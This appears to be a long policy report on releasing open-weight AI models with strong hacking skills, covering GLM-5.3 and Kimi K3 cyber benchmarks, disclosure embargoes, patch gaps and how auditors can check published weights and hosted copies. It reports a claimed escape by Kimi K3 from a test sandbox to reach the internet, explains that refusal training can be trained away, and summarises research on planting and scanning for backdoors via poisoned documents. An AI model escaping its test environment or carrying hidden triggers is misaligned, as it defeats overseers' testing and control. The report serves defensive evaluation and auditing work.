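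For the ExploitBench figure, Z.ai combined the steps that GLM-5.3 achieved on each flaw over three attempts, then averaged across all 41 flaws, so the figure does not mean that the model fully exploited more than half of them. The 130 ExploitGym tasks solved under the longer time budget are 15 per cent of the 869 that Z.ai used. The time budgets are adjusted for how fast each model generates text, so they do not represent actual elapsed time.

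The scores weaken one possible argument for publishing quickly, which is that similar models were already available. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, scored 80.0 per cent on CyberGym, close to GLM-5.3, but only 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench. It solved 36 ExploitGym tasks under the two-hour budget. If Z.ai's measurements are right, the added risk of publishing GLM-5.3 came mainly from its ability to write exploits.

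Press reports disagree about which Anthropic model Z.ai compared with its own. CNA and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attribute the Anthropic scores to Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without cyber safeguards that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Fable 5 is better supported, because Z.ai's model card lists the same scores under "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)" and Axios also named Fable 5 on launch day. The difference matters because a model with safeguards may refuse some tasks, and its score would then understate what the unrestricted version can do. CNA added that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results.

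### 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects

Z.ai also claimed to have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel and Apache software. According to My Big Plunge, security teams in China took part in the search, and experts reviewed the findings and removed duplicates. Z.ai had made only 53 of the vulnerabilities public at launch, so outsiders could check very few.

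Axios attributed the discoveries to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so the total does not measure GLM-5.3's performance specifically. Specialists also contributed, which makes it hard to tell what any model would have found alone. The total is better evidence that Z.ai and its partners could find flaws on a large scale with AI than that someone who downloads the model could do the same.

Reports differ on how serious the flaws were. Axios described more than 1,000 as "critical and high", while My Big Plunge and IlSoftware.it both give an exact count of 1,097 flaws of medium to high severity. The second description is safer to repeat because it makes the weaker claim and appears with the exact count in two reports. Under either description, Z.ai rated at least 1,097 of the flaws, or 45 per cent, as medium or worse, but the number rated high remains uncertain.

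Z.ai used these findings to argue that defenders need open models. In a post quoted by Axios, it wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield." Its Open Source Shield programme would audit selected projects and give their maintainers access to a model for defensive work. According to Axios, Hugging Face said it had already used GLM-5.2 defensively, to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, after the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests.

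Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took the opposite view on 17 August. He linked to the GLM-5.3 launch and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as DeepLearning.AI reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Z.ai both had a commercial interest in their views, because OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's.

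### Which protections survive a download

CNA lists four protections that Z.ai announced. Most of them depend on Z.ai running the model.

| Protection | On Z.ai's hosted service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of risky requests | Yes | No, unless the new operator adds a filter |
| Monitoring of the model's work | Yes | No, unless the new operator adds it |
| Training to refuse malicious tasks | Yes | Yes, but others can train it away |
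| Trusted access to the most sensitive functions | Yes | No |

The repository's contents support this division. The Hugging Face record lists the weights, configuration files, tokenizer, chat template, licence, a description and some benchmark results, but no program for screening requests or monitoring users. Nobody has to apply for access before downloading, although the licence requires some large hosting companies to pass a security review by Z.ai. Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

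Trusted access is the least clear of the four. CNA reported that ordinary customers could use GLM-5.3, while Z.ai reserved its most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. This is more plausible than Axios's report that only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Axios's account cannot describe the whole launch, because coding subscribers were using the model the same day. Hugging Face's demonstration page, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, reproduces an application form for organisations in AI, security, research and technology. It is unclear whether this programme is the same as trusted access.

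It is also unclear how Z.ai separated the reserved functions from the rest of the model. If it blocked them with filters on its servers, then publishing the weights gave every downloader the functions that only verified users had been able to use. If it trained the model to refuse such requests, a downloader would first have to undo that training, which usually takes little compute. The partners might also have used a separate, more capable version that Z.ai never published. Trusted access would still offer much protection after 28 August only in this last case.

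The refusal training is therefore the main protection that could be included in the released weights. CAISI found that the safeguards of the previous model, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help with exploit development when it worked as an agent. Z.ai may have improved on this in GLM-5.3, but the model card reports no refusal rates or other measurements of the refusal training.

### What happened during the two weeks

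Z.ai had said it would use the time to complete security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. The model card doesn't describe which dangers Z.ai tested for, what the tests found or which safeguards changed as a result. The card's recommended citation is a technical report on GLM-5, an earlier model in the series. That report first appeared in February, so it can't provide these details.

The card adds the settings for the cyber benchmarks, including the harness, the time budgets and the websites the agent could reach. In a second article, written after the release, the Italian firm noze singled out these settings as the card's real contribution. They help others repeat the capability tests, but they don't show whether two weeks of work made the model safer.

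It is also uncertain whether Z.ai published the same checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) that it had first hosted and tested. The cyber scores in the card are identical to those in the launch reports. A new run would be unlikely to solve exactly 105 and 130 tasks again, so Z.ai almost certainly reused the old scores. One of the programming scores is also dated 14 August. The simplest explanation is that Z.ai published the model it had announced, but the card would show the same scores if Z.ai had changed the weights without repeating the tests.

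If Z.ai left the weights unchanged, any strengthening was limited to the hosted service and did not protect anyone from a downloaded copy. If it trained the model further, perhaps to refuse more requests, the published scores describe an earlier version. Z.ai could show whether the weights changed by publishing a cryptographic hash of the checkpoint it tested (a short code computed from the files that changes if any of them does) and a note of what it altered.

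The downloadable files contain 753 billion parameters, by Hugging Face's count. Some press reports give lower figures, but these are not evidence of a second version. IlSoftware.it gives 744 billion, which the research firm SemiAnalysis identifies as Z.ai's headline figure for the base model that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share. That figure may leave out an extra layer that speeds up the model by predicting several tokens ahead, since the gap of about 9 billion parameters is roughly the size of one layer. eWeek's figure of 700 billion appears to be rounded.

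There is little evidence of outside assessment before publication. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the two weeks as a safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Partners may well have tested the model, but Z.ai does not mention them in the card, and without their names, methods or findings, their work does not count as an independent audit. Z.ai ran all three cyber benchmarks itself, although the company Proximal ran one of the programming tests in the card and Artificial Analysis ran a test of office work.

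No government body appears to have published an assessment of GLM-5.3 before the weights were released. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after that model's release. At the same pace, an assessment of GLM-5.3 that began on launch day would have finished on 5 September, eight days after the model became available to download.

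## Testing and patching before the weights are public

While a model is available only as a hosted service, outsiders can test it, and defenders can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers can copy it and run it unsupervised. Testers can learn a good deal in a week or two. Repairs usually take longer because people have to check each reported flaw, write a fix and install it.

### Kimi K3's eleven days

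Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company described it as the first open-weight model to approach 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot published the weights with a technical report, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. If it did so on 27 July, K3 was available only as a hosted model for 11 days. Moonshot probably did not present this as a safety delay, since Concordia AI knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly done so before Z.ai in August.

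The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested the model during those days and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. The assessment covers ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws, and The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

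K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, which the institutes considered the strongest open-weight model for hacking as of June. K3 failed to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models did so on 20 on average. In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven.

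One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of how reliably the model can carry out the attack. Assuming the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from under 1 per cent to about 44 per cent. A single success does show that the model is capable of the attack. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

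On both tests, K3 beat GLM-5.2, the strongest model people could already download, so publishing K3's weights would add to what attackers could run themselves. The institutes and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* both led with how far K3 trails the best closed models, but that gap matters less for a decision about publishing weights.

K3's hosted-only period gave little protection. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network, so an attacker willing to leave records could already use it.

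### What testers cannot see through a hosted service

UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, though they do not explain how the hosting limited them. They based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone and consider it less certain than their estimates for other models. CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 also covered capture-the-flag challenges and agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants text that tricks a model into working for them. That report took CAISI 22 days. At the same pace, a full assessment of K3 would have been ready on 7 August, 11 days after the planned publication of the weights.

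The UK AI Security Institute had intended to run its wider set of tests once the weights were public, which would have been too late to inform the decision to publish them. The set includes short tasks, at four levels of difficulty, that each test a specific hacking skill. The two institutes updated their joint assessment on 12 August but still called the results preliminary, and they do not appear to have published a fuller assessment since.

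Even with unlimited time, a tester can use a hosted model only through the provider's software. The provider can add hidden instructions, block some requests or replies, limit how long the model reasons, or run a quantized copy. Filters can make the model look less dangerous than the downloadable weights will be, while hidden instructions or extra tools can make it look more capable. The provider can also change these settings between tests without telling anyone.

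The institutes tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which outsiders can normally do only with the developer's help. K3's safeguards did not block the tests, so they probably did not lower its scores much. Other settings on Moonshot's servers could still have raised or lowered its scores.

Testers with hosted access can also rarely remove a model's refusals or train it to hack better, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This matters especially for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced as a hosted model on 24 October. It promised the weights by 4 November, again 11 days later. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights.

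If the hosted version already included that change, outsiders could confirm the lower exploit scores during those 11 days, but not how easily a downloader could train the ability back. Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 through post-training alone, so further training may also raise a low score after release.

Early access of the kind Inkling's outside testers had does not solve this problem unless it includes the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune the model. A developer worried about leaks could let testers work with the weights on isolated machines it controls. The testers could later use a hash of the files to check whether the published model is the one they tested.

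### The reported escape from a test environment

On 6 August Frontier Security, an American research firm, said that K3 had escaped from a test environment developed by the UK institute. This kind of environment, called a sandbox, confines the model's tools to an isolated machine so that the model has to solve the task without outside information. K3 found loopholes in the sandbox that gave it internet access, according to *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (Moon, 2026). The escape was not part of the July assessment, and the weights were already public when Frontier Security reported it.

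Moonshot did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters, whose report Business Standard published as *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, so the claim that the model escaped rests on one firm's account. If the claim is right, it matters for test scores as well as security, because a model that can get online may look up a published solution instead of working one out.

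The researchers warned that other strong reasoning models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut. A better sandbox is therefore at least part of the remedy, whichever model is being tested. Testers can look for such loopholes during a hosted-only period, because the model's commands run on their machines even though its weights stay on the developer's. If they find a serious problem at that stage, the developer can still suspend access.

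### One flaw, from discovery to installation

The web server nginx had a flaw in the code that copies and moves files. With certain settings, a request that named an unusually short destination could make the server write past the end of a block of memory. The flaw, CVE-2026-27654, is rated high severity. Anthropic (2026) lists it on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard among those its Claude models found in open-source software. Anthropic does not date each step for this flaw, but it describes the usual steps from discovery to fix.

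A model first reports a candidate, which may be a false alarm. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is, and writes a report if the flaw is real. Anthropic sends the report privately to the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code. (It sends other findings straight to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes because they have asked for them.)

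To patch a flaw, the software's maintainers have to understand it, write a fix that does not break anything else, and release a new version. Companies that include the software in their own products have to pass the fix on, and each server stays vulnerable until whoever runs it installs the fix. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, and warns that users may not have widely installed it by then.

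During the patch gap, before users have installed a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. With open-source software, they may be able to start earlier, because a change can appear in the public code before the finished update reaches users. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later used GLM-5.3 to turn fixes into attacks on Firefox in this way, according to the Russian site Linux.org.ru.

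A developer can do harm by publishing a model's weights just after maintainers release many security fixes. Suppose maintainers release fixes for 50 serious flaws in the second week of a delay, and the developer publishes the weights at the end of that week. Attackers can then study the fixes to locate the flaws and use the model to help exploit them, while most users have yet to update. If tests show that the model can turn fixes into exploits, the developer should wait until most users have installed the fixes.

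### Fourteen days and ninety days

People who report a flaw usually agree with the maintainers on an embargo, a period during which both sides keep the details private. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws the company finds in other organisations' software, whether through AI agents or manual review.

Ninety days is a common limit for an embargo. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an email discussion among open-source security specialists, Stanley (2026) gives it as the maximum for the large projects whose vulnerability reports he coordinates. Dahlman (2026) gives a maximum of 14 days there for flaws disclosed to the mailing lists involved. Two weeks may be enough when a fix is nearly ready and distributors only have to prepare their updates, but it leaves very little time for a flaw that nobody has checked yet.

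Z.ai's delay also lasted 14 days. If the company reported a flaw on the day it announced GLM-5.3, a 90-day embargo would have run until 12 November, 76 days after the weights came out. Z.ai would have had to report the flaw by 30 May for the embargo to end by the release on 28 August.

Some maintainers doubt that embargoes still make sense for flaws that AI finds. Stanley wrote that his projects' processes were "bursting at the seams" under the number of reports, and that he was tempted to assume others could easily find anything a researcher had found with a language model. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, agreed that maintainers should treat such flaws as already public, and cited duplicate reports as evidence. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle later wrote in the same thread that maintainers of the Linux kernel and several DNS servers seemed to agree. On this view, secrecy does little to stop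 attackers and makes repairs harder to organise.

The argument is strongest for flaws that widely available models can find. An embargo can still protect users from a flaw that only an unreleased model can find, while the developer holds the weights and monitors the hosted service. Publishing the weights removes much of that protection, even if the embargo agreed with the maintainers has not ended. For a flaw that Z.ai reported on 14 August, a 90-day embargo would have provided only two weeks of secrecy before others could search for it with their own copies of GLM-5.3.

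### Z.ai's 53 public findings

Z.ai lists its findings in a public disclosure ledger, *披露账本*. At launch, 53 of the 2,436 flaws (about 2.2 per cent) were public. The Italian firm noze found the same figures on 18 August, four days into the delay. Neither count shows how many flaws were public, or fixed, when the weights came out ten days later.

The 2.2 per cent does not measure the share of flaws fixed. Maintainers may already have fixed some of the 2,383 while Z.ai withheld the details to give users time to update. My Big Plunge reported that the findings were under embargo while Z.ai notified the affected projects, so other flaws were probably still waiting for a fix, and some maintainers may not yet have heard about theirs. A disclosed flaw may also be unpatched, since a researcher may publish the details when an embargo runs out.

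In the ledger, Z.ai rated 107 of the flaws as critical, 990 as high, 1,286 as medium and 53 as low. Some reports described the 1,097 flaws in the top two categories as medium to high, but Axios correctly called them "critical and high". These are Z.ai's own ratings, and maintainers may disagree with them. The 53 low-rated flaws are not the same as the 53 public ones, which include high-rated flaws in the Linux kernel and FreeBSD.

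Z.ai calculated that the flaws had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years on average. Many of them probably lasted because finding them took more skilled work than anyone had put in. A downloadable model reduces the work required, so the flaws' age doesn't show that they could safely go unpatched for a few more weeks.

### Project Glasswing and the repair queue

Z.ai said it would share GLM-5.3 with selected launch partners before widening access. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as calling the company's approach "a kind of 'Project Glasswing' with Chinese characteristics". In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a consortium of Western companies access to Claude Mythos Preview.

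The two programmes differ most in how long the partners' advantage can last. Anthropic was still restricting Mythos to vetted organisations in August, and it can continue indefinitely because the model is closed. Z.ai's partners had two weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

Anthropic publishes much more about what happened to its findings. The table gives its counts, as of 2 November 2026, for flaws its models found over the previous year.

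| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The 5,087 reports went to 680 open-source projects. They include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, some of which may be false alarms. The counts cover only Anthropic's reports to these projects, so they leave out anything Glasswing partners found and fixed in their own products. They also combine reports from Mythos Preview and other Claude models, so they do not measure what the partners' early access achieved.

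Finding candidates was the fastest part of the work. The outside firms had reviewed about 17 per cent of them, and Anthropic says human review limits how quickly it can report flaws. Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the reported flaws. That share will probably rise, because some of the reports were only days old and maintainers may have made fixes that Anthropic does not know about. Even so, 629 patches in a year averages about 12 a week. The pace may have been faster in later months, but maintainers could patch only a small part of the backlog during a two-week delay.

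Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding before it reveals the details, so outsiders can later confirm that the description has not changed. The hash does not prove when Anthropic found the flaw, because the dates come from the company's own records.

### Evidence for a longer delay

At 12 patches a week, maintainers would need about 91 weeks to fix the 1,097 flaws that Z.ai rated critical or high. It could take much less time, since the flaws are spread over many projects that can work in parallel. But a developer that waited for every fix might never publish, so a long backlog of unpatched flaws is not enough to justify an extension.

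The case for extending the delay is stronger when the maintainers of widely used software have confirmed serious flaws and expect to fix them by a certain date. Suppose the maintainers of a popular web server need three more weeks to release a fix, and past updates suggest that most users will install it within another two. A five-week extension should then give most users time to install the fix before the weights are public. If the maintainers cannot say when they will finish, the developer has less reason to think waiting will help.

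The developer should also check whether attackers can find the same flaws without the new model. It could run the best existing open-weight model on the same code several times, with a similar budget. If the new model found 100 serious flaws and the existing one finds 80 of them, withholding the new weights mainly protects users from the other 20. Duplicate reports like those Lang described give a rougher indication of whether the flaws can be found without the new model. This comparison would have been useful for GLM-5.3, because GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, may have found some of Z.ai's 2,436 flaws.

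Results from outside tests could also justify more time. K3 never ran its own code in the ExploitBench tests. If modest extra training had enabled it to do so on several flaws, Moonshot would have had good reason to postpone releasing the weights, because it could not withdraw them afterward. A request from testers for more time is weaker evidence, but a developer should take it seriously if the testers can say which test is unfinished, when they will complete it and what result would count against release.

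## Checking the published files

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can examine the files directly. An auditor first establishes which files were published and by whom, then checks that they are safe to load, and compares the settings with the documentation. The auditor looks for behaviour hidden in the weights last because this is hardest, and nobody has a method that can rule out such behaviour.

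DoorDash, an American food-delivery company that uses Chinese open-weight models, already does some of this. It described its practice to two congressional committees investigating the use of such models. The committees began their inquiry in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and the coding-software company Anysphere, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Uren (2026) quotes the committees' report, in which DoorDash says it was "validating model files with cryptographic hashes, permitting only secure file formats". The company also treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. This is DoorDash's own account, and it does not specify which formats the company allows or where it gets the hashes for comparison.

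### Revision and hashes

The auditor starts by recording the hosting site, the publisher's account, the repository and the revision (an identifier for one exact state of the files). The Hugging Face record of *GLM-5.3* lists the account as zai-org and the revision after the 4 September change as aca966e (the first seven of 40 characters). The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* advises users to log the approved version in their risk assessment, deployment configuration and model inventory. It warns against using a reference such as "latest" in production, because the files behind it can change.

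The next step is to compute a cryptographic hash of every file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. A file that contains only the word "hello" has a hash beginning 2cf24dba, and changing the word to "Hello" gives a hash beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two files with matching hashes almost certainly contain the same bytes.

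The auditor also needs a trustworthy hash to compare against. Hugging Face stores large files separately from the rest of the repository and keeps a small pointer to each one that includes the file's SHA-256 hash. Checking GLM-5.3's 141 weight files against these pointers would reveal a damaged download, but not files replaced by an intruder who had taken over Z.ai's account, because the pointers would change too. Z.ai also published the weights on ModelScope, so comparing the copies on the two sites is a modest extra check.

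A matching hash doesn't show how the developer trained or tested the model. Suppose a developer runs its benchmarks on checkpoint A, trains the model further, and publishes the result as checkpoint B. Everyone who downloads B gets a matching hash, even though the benchmark scores came from A. The hash would also match if the training data had contained the benchmark answers, or if B produced dangerous advice.

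Hashes can also differ for reasons other than tampering. Saving the same weights in fewer, larger files changes the hashes, and a quantized copy has different bytes by design. Hugging Face lists 37 quantized and three fine-tuned versions on the model card for *GLM-5.3*, and Z.ai's hashes cannot verify any of them. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, which makes it easier for a single party to introduce harmful behaviour. Anyone who uses a modified copy therefore has to trust both the original developer and whoever modified it.

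### What a signature adds

A digital signature connects files to a publisher. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing AI models from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The signing program lists every file in the release with its hash, signs the list and saves the result as a separate file. The list can cover the weights, configuration and tokenizer, so replacing the tokenizer makes verification fail even if the weights are intact.

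The person checking has to know whose signature to expect, because the standard accepts not only company certificates but also self-signed certificates and bare keys, which an impostor could create. It also supports Sigstore, which can tie a signature to a login identity. IBM tells users of its Granite models to verify that the signature came from a particular IBM account, through IBM's own login service.

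The repository for IBM's *granite-4.1-8b* contains such a signature. IBM's instructions exclude only Git's own files from the check, so even an edit to the description would invalidate the old signature. The latest description and signature are both about a month newer than the weights, which is consistent with this. IBM still calls signing an experimental feature.

NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. Its software also compares checksums when it downloads a model, but users have to verify the signature separately. The catalogue entry for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (NVIDIA, 2026) lists two versions with the same upload time on 11 August, both marked "Signed". One is 61.3 gigabytes and the other 20.1, so they cannot contain the same files. Valid signatures would show that NVIDIA published both, but not which one produced a given test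 result.

None of the 155 files in GLM-5.3's repository is a signature file, and the model card does not mention a signature published elsewhere. An auditor can establish that the files came from Z.ai's Hugging Face account, but cannot independently confirm that Z.ai approved them.

Successful verification rules out only changes made after a model was signed. Maruseac and colleagues write that it confirms a model as untampered and authentic, but a developer can sign a model without knowing that someone poisoned its training data.

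### Files that can run code

Some model files can give an attacker control of the computer that loads them. Files in pickle, an older Python format, can contain code that runs during loading, and attackers have uploaded pickle models to Hugging Face that steal passwords or open a remote connection to the victim's machine. Oxford treats files ending in .pkl, .pt, .pth and .bin as higher risk and recommends safetensors, a format that stores only the weights and a header describing them. All of GLM-5.3's weight files use safetensors.

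Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that someone could append extra data to a safetensors file without making it invalid. An attacker could use this to build a file that two programs would read as different models. An auditor should use a current version of the library and compare the size described in each file's header with the file's actual size.

An auditor can do a rough version of this check for GLM-5.3 without downloading the weights. Hugging Face counts about 751.2 billion parameters stored in one byte each and 2.1 billion in two bytes each, which comes to 755.4 gigabytes. It reports 755.7 gigabytes of storage for the repository. The difference of about 250 megabytes has to hold the headers, tokenizer and other small files, so it is too small for a second set of weights. A small malicious program could still fit, so the auditor still needs to check each file.

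A model can also come with separate code. GLM-5.3's repository contains no Python files, because Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, already supports its architecture. The loading instructions on the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, however, include a setting called "trust_remote_code", which lets Transformers run Python code from the repository.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, classes such settings as high risk. Its *LC LLM Model Download Decision Guide* recommends treating a model download like a software installation, with a basic security review before anyone runs it. A reviewer would look for code that contacts other machines, reads unrelated files or starts other programs. The first run should use an isolated machine and the exact revision the reviewer read.

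Kimi K3's weights are also in safetensors, so a rule that checks only the format of the weights would not block the code bundled with them. If DoorDash's rule works that way, the company needs a separate one for bundled code.

### Settings that disagree with the documentation

The auditor then compares the configuration, tokenizer and chat template with the model card. GLM-5.3's configuration shows that Z.ai stored 99.7 per cent of the parameters at 8-bit precision. The card does not give the precision Z.ai used for the cyber benchmarks, so anyone repeating them may be using a slightly different model. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so the auditor can also compare their tokenizers, and any difference should have an explanation.

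The chat template matches the card on the two settings the card explains. Reasoning effort defaults to "max", and the template keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation unless the user clears it, which the card recommends for ordinary chat. Two operators with identical weights can therefore send the model different text if their settings differ.

The "enable_thinking" setting from GLM-5.2 no longer works in GLM-5.3, and this change is missing from the card. A user reported on the discussion page for *GLM-5.3* that turning the setting off did not stop the model from reasoning, and that the reasoning appeared in the ordinary answer instead of its own field. Someone replied that the new template ignores the setting and that GLM-5.3 has no mode without reasoning. An auditor could have found the change by comparing the two models' templates, but not by comparing GLM-5.3's template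 with its card.

Templates can also add text that the user never sees. When a user attaches an image, GLM-5.3's template replaces it with a reminder that the model cannot process images and should try other methods. This is harmless, but someone could add a harmful instruction in the same way. An auditor should therefore read the whole template and print the exact text it produces for a few sample conversations.

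### Changes after release

A review applies only to the revision the auditor examined. Z.ai changed the chat template of a related model, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, and asked everyone who had downloaded it before 00:30 Beijing time on 27 August to download the template again. A user noticed that one change had removed image support from the template. Z.ai replied that this was a mistake and that the current version supported images. Anyone who had downloaded the faulty template could have concluded that the model itself could not handle images.

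Developers often edit a model's published files after release. The repository for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* had 17 recorded changes about two months after release, including one to the chat template. An auditor should log the date of each change, the files affected and the tests to repeat. Z.ai accepted one change to *GLM-5.3* that only corrected which dataset a benchmark result refers to, so it doesn't require retesting the model.

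A template change, by contrast, calls for new tests. A change to the *GLM-5.3* template was still under discussion in late November, when a contributor proposed edits to make it work in llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers.

### Hidden behaviour in the weights

A model can pass all of these checks and still contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has trained into the weights to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The files look normal because the backdoor consists of ordinary weights. War on the Rocks warns that such a model can also pass leading safety benchmarks. As evidence of the danger, it cites the security firm Protect AI, which had identified more than 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. But a file can be suspicious because it might run code when loaded, so the figure does not show how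 many models have backdoors in their weights.

A developer may not know that its model has a backdoor, because outsiders could plant one through web pages that end up in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

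About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents. The study does not establish whether so few would be enough for a model as large as GLM-5.3, or for more complicated behaviour such as writing insecure code. But it suggests that a developer could easily miss the documents in a large dataset. Outside auditors usually can't look for them because they don't have the training data.

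People who examine the published weights can record the calculations inside the model, alter parts of it, and compare it with an earlier version, while a hosted service normally returns only the model's answers. The developer cannot see what they are looking for.

Microsoft researchers used this access to build a backdoor scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). Models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat parts of its training data. It tests fragments of that text as possible triggers, checking for unusual patterns in the model's output and in its attention (the mechanism that relates words to one another). The person running the scanner does not need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance.

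For backdoors that produced a fixed phrase, the scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models, missing about 12 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as one in five. The method works less well when the hidden behaviour varies from one answer to the next, as insecure code would. The largest models tested had about 14 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 is more than 50 times as large.

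Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a fixed-phrase backdoor. If the scanner misses 12 per cent of these backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.3 per cent. This figure does not apply to other kinds of backdoor, especially one designed to evade the scanner.

Trying every possible trigger is not practical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, which would take about 32 years to test at a million per second. A trigger could also be longer, or depend on the meaning of a request instead of its exact words.

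The congressional report also cautioned that ordinary security evaluations might miss problems in Chinese models. Uren replied that any AI system could have hidden risks, wherever it was made. That seems right, and customers of a closed model have even less opportunity to look for them. DoorDash decided to treat the model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which can limit the damage from an undetected backdoor.

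The table lists what an auditor can learn from each check. Most of the checks concern the files, so the auditor still has to find out separately whether a hosted service runs the same weights and whether the cyber results can be reproduced.

| Check | Evidence produced | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Repository and revision | The exact set of files under review | Whether the account holder approved them |
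| Cryptographic hashes | The download has the same bytes as the reference | Honest training, safe behaviour, and whether these weights earned the published scores |
| Publisher's signature | The holder of a known identity or key signed these files | Problems introduced before signing, or a stolen key |
| File format | Loading the weights should not run hidden code | Flaws in the loading software, and data added to the files |
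| Bundled code | A reviewer found nothing harmful in this revision | Flaws the reviewer missed, and later versions |
| Configuration, tokenizer and chat template | The settings match the documentation, or differ in known ways | Settings the developer used but did not document |
| Log of later changes | Which files changed, when, and which tests to repeat | The effect of each change until someone tests it |
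| Backdoor scan | No trigger found of the kinds the scanner can detect | Missed triggers, other kinds of backdoor, and accuracy on very large models |

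## Checking that a hosted copy runs the published model

Someone who uses GLM-5.3 through a hosting company can't check the model's files against a hash, as someone who downloads them can. The company may offer a model under that name while running the published weights with unusual settings, running a quantized copy, or sending some requests to a cheaper model. An auditor usually has to work out from the replies whether the service still behaves like the model that others tested.

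### Why one name can cover different behaviour

A hosting company chooses most of the serving artifacts, and each choice can change the replies. An outdated chat template changes the text the model receives. A low limit on conversation length can make an agent lose the early steps of a long task. The company may also add hidden instructions, or filters that block security questions the published model would answer.

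Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported odd benchmark scores, and the company traced many of them to wrong sampling settings, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.

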